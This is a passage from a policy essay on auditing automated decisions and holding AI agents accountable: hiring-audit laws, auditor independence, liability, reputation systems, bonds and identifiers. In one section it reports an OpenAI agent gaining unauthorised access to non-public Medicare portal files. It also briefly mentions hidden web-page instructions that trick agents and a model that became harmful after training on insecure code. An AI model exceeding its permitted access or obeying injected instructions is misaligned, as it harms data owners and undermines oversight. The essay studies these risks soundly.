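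Impact ratios also don't show whether any rejection was correct. An employer who chose applicants at random would usually get a good ratio. To find errors, an auditor has to use cases with known answers or trace a sample of real cases from the original records to the final letter. At Dana's agency, tracing her case would mean asking her employer when it paid her.

### New York's hiring audits

New York City has the best-studied audit law for automated decisions. Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, a page by DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, information about the audit must be public and candidates must be notified.

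For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for these documents as a job applicant would, spending up to half an hour on each employer. Among 391 employers, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. These low counts don't establish that nearly all the employers were breaking the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies to them, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers said it didn't.

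The published results were suspiciously good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Withholding an audit can be rational because the city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one violation, but a bad audit could help rejected applicants win a much larger lawsuit. The law sets no minimum ratio, so it would allow an employer to publish a terrible result and keep using the tool.

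The city did little to find offenders. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's helpline, and 75 per cent never reached the department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve.

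Another law could easily fix some of the faults. The city keeps no central collection of audits, and Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours finding 116 of them. Employers sometimes replaced an old audit with a new one, which made it hard to see whether a tool had improved. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), written by members of an audit company, lists data requirements and data reliability among the problems that future laws should address.

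### Who picks the auditor

Local Law 144 requires auditors to be independent, but the employer chooses and pays them. An auditor who wants the work again next year has a reason to be lenient. The hope of repeat business gave medieval merchants a reason to treat their partners honestly, but here it works against the public because the auditor's customer is the company being audited.

The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Around half continued to choose and pay their own auditors. The others were randomly assigned an auditor, who received a fixed fee from a central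 fund. Independent technicians repeated some measurements to check the auditors' work, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Auditors chosen by the plants reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates in the air. The repeated measurements indicated that 59 per cent actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants they audited also reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports.

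The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the repeated measurements or the accuracy payments. Still, a city could copy the whole arrangement for hiring tools by charging employers a fee and assigning the auditors itself. Repeating the measurements would be the difficult part, because a second auditor, unlike a technician putting a second probe in a chimney, needs the employer to provide the same records. The city would need the legal power to demand them.

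### Auditing a model and auditing its use

Employers usually lease hiring software, and *Null Compliance* notes that their auditors typically can't see the developer's training data or the model's inner workings. The developer has access to both but may not know how each employer uses the model's scores. Auditing the model therefore requires different evidence from auditing how it is used.

An auditor can test a model with invented cases. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that make decisions about people, contains made-up profiles that differ only in the name, like the paired applications in Arcuschin and colleagues' study. The developer can run such tests before anyone uses the system. But the results don't show how many real applicants an employer will reject, because the employer's applicants may be quite unlike the invented ones. To find that out, the auditor needs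 the employer's own records.

Some unfairness appears only in the steps before a decision. *AgentFairBench* measures whether an agent asks for more evidence about candidates from some groups than about others, which New York's audits don't examine. If Dana's agency asked irregular earners for six payslips and everyone else for one, more irregular earners would give up, even if the agency judged every completed file fairly.

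An agency can also misuse a good model. If two agencies buy the same program, and one calls the employer after each flag while the other stops the payment, an audit of the model will give both agencies the same result. An auditor examining how the agencies use the program would look at how long payments stop, what officials check, and whether corrections reach everyone with the same problem.

Recent proposals to audit the largest AI developers mostly concern the developers and their models. Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of these developers. California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. In September 2026, six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls and an external auditor, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord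 to 'self-police' AI development*. The accord is voluntary, so it does poorly on the third test. Even a strict audit of a developer would reveal little about how a benefits office uses the developer's model.

### Certificates, incident reports, ombudsmen and courts

Certification means testing a product before people rely on it. Underwriters Laboratories began testing electrical equipment in Chicago in 1894 with money from fire insurers. The insurers had a strong reason to want honest tests because they paid when faulty wiring burned down a building. Programs are harder to certify than lamps because their behavior can change with an update or a new group of claimants. A certificate for Dana's program would have to name the version and use that were tested, and expire when either changed. It would also help if whoever paid for the test lost money when the program made mistakes.

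Incident reporting catches faults that tests miss. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes their names and shares the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate pilots, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A similar scheme could let benefits officials report problems, such as late wages repeatedly producing false marks. Pilots have a personal interest in preventing crashes, but officials lose nothing when a claimant's payment stops. Claimants and their advisers should therefore be able to report problems too. The body that receives the reports would also need a way to make agencies respond.

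An ombudsman investigates complaints for people who couldn't easily pursue them alone. In Finland, the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman took up the case of a man after the company Svea Ekonomi refused him credit for an online purchase. The company's scoring system used sex, first language, age and place of residence, and he would have got the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. In 2018 a tribunal prohibited the company from using this method and threatened it with a €100,000 fine. The ombudsman passes all three tests because it learned how the scoring worked, had no stake in the company and could go to a tribunal with the power to stop the practice. The Dutch ombudsman who reported on 232 families in 2017 saw the harm just as clearly, but could only make recommendations.

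Liability gives organisations a reason to look for faults before anyone complains. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in employment decisions. Older laws can also create liability. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a US government lawsuit over software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. An applicant discovered this by applying twice with different dates of birth.

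Most people won't think of suing, and many losses are too small to justify a lawsuit or an appeal. Suppose a faulty program costs 10,000 people €200 each, or €2 million altogether. If only 1 per cent of them sue and recover their money, the company pays €20,000, which may be much less than the cost of fixing the program. Liability works better if people can sue together, as the victims of Robodebt did, or if a regulator can sue for them.

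### Reassurance without protection

Critics worry that weak checks are worse than none, because people relax when they hear that somebody is checking. A company could comply with New York's law by publishing evidence that its software was biased, but after the law took effect, some news outlets described it as making companies prove that their software was free of bias. Gerchick and colleagues mention the fear of "audit washing", in which an organisation uses a superficial audit to make a dubious system look respectable. Das and colleagues have a similar concern that registers can create an appearance of accountability while giving affected people little help in challenging a decision.

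Murray-Rust and colleagues draw on a distinction between effective transparency and nominal transparency, in which an organisation releases information that its audience can't understand or use. By that standard, much of what New York's employers published was only nominally transparent. None of the audit reports in *Null Compliance* explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply.

I think the critics are right about the danger, but that isn't a reason for governments to abandon these checks. The Comptroller could find 17 potential problems only because the law had made companies publish something, and researchers could notice that Chinook was missing only because Canada had a register. Without the law and the register, the programs would still be in use and outsiders would know even less about them. But the checks help only if somebody examines the documents and officials respond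 to the findings.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that organisations often have their own reasons for secrecy, even when they say they are protecting trade secrets or preventing people from gaming the system. They propose that organisations first publish error rates for different groups, which they can do without revealing trade secrets or making the system easier to game. If the rates look bad, the organisation should have to justify them or disclose more information.

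In the earlier example, the program flagged honest claimants with irregular wages about six times as often as other honest claimants. Under this proposal, a gap of that size would require Dana's agency to explain itself. If the agency said that fraudsters would exploit the details, it could show those details to a regulator or a court and give the public only a summary.

The regulator might be lenient or incompetent, so it needs testing as well. Someone could give it, or any other auditor, a program with a deliberate fault, such as counting two months' wages as one month's, and see whether the auditor finds it. If the auditor approves the faulty program, the public should hear about that too.

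## What would let people deal with AI agents as they deal with strangers?

An auditor can examine the program at Dana's agency because it does one job for one organisation. An AI agent might deal with thousands of people in a week, on behalf of somebody none of them has met. Medieval merchants also dealt with strangers, and relied on reputation, records and courts to keep those strangers honest. These can work for AI agents only if somebody faces consequences when an agent misbehaves.

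### Dana's agent and the agency's agent

Suppose Dana asks an AI agent to find her a cheaper flat. Then an agent from the benefits agency messages her and offers to restart her payments if she repays €300 over a year. She needs to know whose agent each one is, what it is allowed to commit to and who pays if it does harm, but the risks differ.

| | The agent looking for a flat | The agency's agent |
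|---|---|---|
| Whose agent is it? | Does its developer earn commission from landlords? | Did the agency send it, or did a fraudster? |
| What may it commit to? | Can it sign a lease without asking her? | Must the agency honour its offer? |
| Who pays if it does harm? | Does she lose the deposit if the flat doesn't exist? | Who repays her if it got the debt wrong? |

Dana's own agent may not serve her interests as well as it seems to. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) warns that agents could be biased towards certain marketplaces, or that outsiders could manipulate their choices. Even an agent that puts her interests first can misjudge what she wants, because nobody can list in advance everything that matters to them about a flat. Dana can switch to another agent or limit what this one spends, but she has no such control over the agency's agent.

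The law on human agents is a starting point. Hadfield and Koh note that it usually holds the principal, the person or firm the agent acts for, responsible only for what the agent does within its actual or apparent authority. Apparent authority is what the other side can reasonably believe the principal has allowed. If courts treated AI agents the same way, Dana might be able to hold the agency to its offer, but a landlord might also be able to hold her to a lease her agent signed without permission.

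### How an AI agent differs from a human stranger

A human letting agent has one body, one name and perhaps a licence he could lose, so Dana can deal with him without knowing much about his character. The owner of an AI agent can run a thousand copies of it, and rename or delete any that get a bad reputation. It may be unclear how many agents Dana is dealing with. *How to Count AIs* (2026) asks whether 18 agents with separate tasks and memories count as 18 actors, or as one if they work together closely enough.

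An update can change an agent overnight while its name stays the same, so its good record may come from a version no longer in use. The effects of an update can also be hard to predict. Hadfield and Koh cite an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write insecure code, and it also advised a user with marital troubles to hire an assassin.

An AI agent has no savings or career to lose, so a penalty works only if it reaches the owner. If a market bans one copy of the agent, the owner can start another.

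An agent's good behaviour in tests is also weak evidence that it will behave well in use. Tests cover only some situations, and strangers will try to trick a working agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that a certificate should claim only what testers can feasibly know, which may not include whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

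AI agents are easier to hold to account than people in one respect. An owner can record everything an agent does, which nobody could do with a travelling merchant.

### When a new name costs nothing

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) stud ​ies disposable names on the early internet. It describes a woman who gained sympathy in an online support group by inventing an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members found her out, she moved on to other groups. People who have met someone like this become suspicious of every newcomer, including the honest ones.

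In one model, people meet a random partner each round. If both are honest, each gains 1. Someone who cheats an honest partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. When names are permanent, people can punish a cheat in the next round, which is enough to keep everyone honest. When new names are free, the cheat comes back as a newcomer and nobody recognises him.

The group can still deter him by treating newcomers badly enough that no established member wants to become one again. Friedman and Resnick call this paying dues. Suppose that a tenth of the people leave after each round and newcomers replace them, and that established members cheat the newcomers they meet with probability $q$. An established member who cheats another one gains an extra 1. He has a 90 per cent chance of still being there in the next round, when he will be a newcomer. Nine times in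 ten he will then meet an established member, which costs him $2q$ on average compared with keeping his old name. One time in ten he will meet another newcomer and miss the chance to cheat that person, which costs him $q$. He stays honest if

$$0.9\times(0.9\times 2q+0.1\times q)\ge 1$$

so $q$ must be at least about 0.58. Established members therefore have to cheat newcomers more than half the time, and the average gain per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better.

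Dues can be milder, such as having to deliver before being paid. A market could require this of new AI agents, but an owner could give hundreds of agents a track record at once by having them deal with one another.

### A reputation for a few cents

A public system called ERC-8004 already lets anyone register an AI agent and rate other people's. It opened in January 2026 and keeps its records on blockchains, which are shared databases that no single company controls. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found more than 170,000 registrations on three blockchains by 13 May, but most were placeholders. Depending on the blockchain, only 3 to 15 per cent had a valid file listing at least one service.

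The rules prohibit owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can open other accounts and use those. At the typical price, a hundred fake ratings would cost about $5.50 to post on Ethereum, the most expensive of the three blockchains. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59 to 91 per cent of reviewers as apparently working together under multiple identities. When they removed these reviewers' ratings, 16 per cent of the rated agents on Ethereum had no valid ratings left. On the other two blockchains, the figures were 78 and 87 per cent. Owners can also transfer a registration to someone else, so a swindler could buy one that already has good ratings.

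Buyers can't tell from a rating, even an honest one, how much money they can safely risk. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a buyer's agent that pays whenever a score is high enough could lose any amount, because nothing in the score limits the payment. It proposes basing the limit on how much honest agents are prepared to risk on a group of agents. Adding fake members to the group doesn't raise that limit.

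### How large a bond has to be

In the earlier example of the medieval traders, a cheat gained 2 but lost 18 through his ruined reputation. Suppose the owner of an AI agent can also gain 2 by cheating, and can then register the agent again under a new name for free. If buyers treat the new name like any other, he loses nothing, so reputation doesn't deter him even if everyone hears what the agent did under its old name.

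The market could instead make him deposit a bond, which he forfeits if it catches him. If that happens in a quarter of cases, a bond of $B$ deters him only if

$$0.25\times B\ge 2$$

so it must be at least 8. A bond of 4 is twice what he gains by cheating, but he would lose only 1 on average and still come out ahead.

Bonds are harder to rely on when agents can be copied. If one bond of 8 covers a hundred copies of an agent and they all cheat on the same day, the owner gains 200 and loses at most 8. The bond therefore has to grow with the number of deals in progress. This is expensive for honest owners, who would have to set aside 400 to cover 50 deals.

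*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) finds a similar trade-off in a mathematical model. A deposit makes cheating less attractive, but it also makes honest business more costly, which can affect how much effort an honest owner puts into quality. In the model, an owner with an excellent record has the most to lose by cheating, but he can also steal the most, because a good reputation brings in more business and so puts more money within the agent's reach. Which matters more depends partly on how quickly he could rebuild his business after cheating.

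Somebody also has to decide when an owner forfeits a bond. If that judge wrongly punishes 1 per cent of honest deals, a bond of 8 costs an honest owner 0.08 per deal on average. Friedman and Resnick mention that an entry fee avoids this problem, because everyone pays it and no judge is needed.

### Finding someone who can pay

A bond covers only what the owner deposited. For larger losses, Dana needs to find the owner. Chan and colleagues propose linking each agent to a legal person (a human or an organisation), much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. The public needn't see the name, as long as an authorised body can find it after an accident. They also propose an identifier for each running copy, because copies of one agent can have different users and behave differently.

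An identifier is little use without a record of what the agent did. If Dana's agent hired a second agent to check the landlord, and the second relied on a third, she would need that record to find where a mistake began. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging every agent's actions and every handover between agents, and deciding in advance who is responsible for what. It notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires those who follow it to keep such logs.

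Banks and many websites identify their users, so they can often trace an agent's actions to a customer. But when Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025, no comparable system existed for agents dealing with each other. ERC-8004 gives agents public identifiers but doesn't require a verified owner, so it wouldn't help Dana find anyone to sue.

Hadfield and Koh discuss two ways to assign responsibility. The law could require every agent that makes contracts to have a registered human or organisation that answers for everything it does. Alternatively, it could treat the agent as a legal person, like a company, with assets that a court can seize. The second option seems riskier for Dana. If the agent's owner left only €50 in its account, she might win her case but recover only €50. To prevent this, lawmakers would have to require the agent to hold a minimum amount, which would work much like a bond.

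### Limits on authority, and insurance

Dana could prevent some losses by letting her agent search and send messages but requiring it to ask before it pays or signs anything. Some software for building agents already includes such approval steps. Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore requests that are too frequent or too complicated. If her agent asked 40 times a day, Dana would probably start approving without reading. It makes more sense for the agent to ask only when a mistake would be serious or hard to undo.

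The landlord also needs to know about these limits, or he may think he has a lease when he doesn't. A certificate attached to the agent could state how much authority it has. Someone would also need to check the certifier. Chan and colleagues mention TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. One study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without it, perhaps because the operators of dubious sites had more reason to want one.

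Some mistakes can be reversed. Banks already cancel fraudulent payments, and a similar procedure could cover payments that an agent made in error. But if the agent gave notice on Dana's old flat and the landlord has let it to someone else, a refund won't get the flat back. Easy refunds could also make owners and developers less careful, so Chan and colleagues suggest making refunds conditional on paying an insurance premium or bearing part of the loss.

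Insurance could pay Dana even if the agent's owner were bankrupt, and insurers would have a reason to refuse cover to badly designed agents. But copies of the same agent tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 copies of one agent, each with a 1 per cent chance of causing a €1,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about €100,000. If a faulty update makes every copy cause that loss, the insurer owes €10 million at once. It would therefore need large reserves or a limit on how many copies of one agent it covered.

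### Who told Medicare?

An incident in Australia shows how much can depend on an agent's owner reporting what the agent did. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained unauthorised access to non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing its agents' past activity. It told the government on 10 September by emailing an address for tips from the public. Staff at the agency responsible for Medicare saw the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent.

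The government received notice 83 days after the incident and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew about it. The damage seems to have been small. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and that the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor". But the government's own systems hadn't detected the breach, and Prime Minister Albanese said investigators would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

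OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that reporting such breaches was voluntary and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. On 10 November Albanese said that the government would make reporting mandatory and create a regulator that could impose penalties, under a bill planned for 2027. The official recommendation was only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

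If companies had to report within three days of discovering an incident, the government would have known by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier. But a deadline that starts at discovery could not have shortened the nearly eight weeks before OpenAI recorded the breach. To shorten that delay, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents, and start the deadline when a careful company would have noticed the incident.

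Nobody disputed that the agent was OpenAI's. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of parliament (White, *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). Legal responsibility is less clear. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, the federal police hadn't opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the company wasn't expected to face consequences. The government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent this kind of misconduct, presumably because it is hard to show that anyone intended what an agent did.

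### Privacy, gatekeepers and ordinary law

If every agent can be traced to a person, somebody holds a record of what people use their agents for. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that thieves could steal such information and that less anonymity could endanger people or discourage whistleblowers. Someone who uses an agent to ask about HIV treatment has good reason to keep her name off the request.

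Friedman and Resnick propose a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary gives each person only one name for a given market, without learning which name it is. They compare the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto a letter with the new name on it. A cheat then can't come back under another trusted name, which restores the value of reputation, and everyone's identity stays private. But Dana can't sue a person nobody can identify, so the method would suit small purchases and support groups better than leases.

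Whoever issues identifiers can also decide who gets to trade. Guilds used their membership lists to exclude competitors, and a large technology company could do the same by recognising only agents that use its own system. Fees and bonds can also exclude people unintentionally. Friedman and Resnick imagine a market in which a given fee matters a hundred times less to rich participants than to poor ones. In their model, a fee would have to be more than 100 to deter the rich from cheating, but a poor participant gains only about 10 from a lifetime of honest trade and would stay away. Public rules on who can get an identifier, with a right of appeal, would reduce the danger, as would requiring identifiers only for deals that could do serious harm.

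A more basic objection is that ordinary liability law is enough. A shop is responsible for what it sells whether a person or a program took the order, and courts have long applied old rules to new machines. Special rules for agents might also become obsolete within a few years. Hadfield and Koh think new rules will probably be necessary, because the law rarely holds people liable for what they couldn't foresee or control. If an owner tells an agent to "go make $1 million" and it defrauds someone, the owner may be able to say he didn't foresee the fraud.

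I think ordinary law could deal with many of the cases Dana is likely to face. If the benefits agency's agent miscalculates her debt, she knows where to find the agency, and a court could reasonably hold organisations responsible for what their software negotiates. The law helps her much less if a fake landlord's agent takes her deposit and disappears, because she can't sue the agent's owner if she can't identify him, or recover money he doesn't have. Identifiers and bonds would fill those gaps without requiring a whole new law of AI agents.
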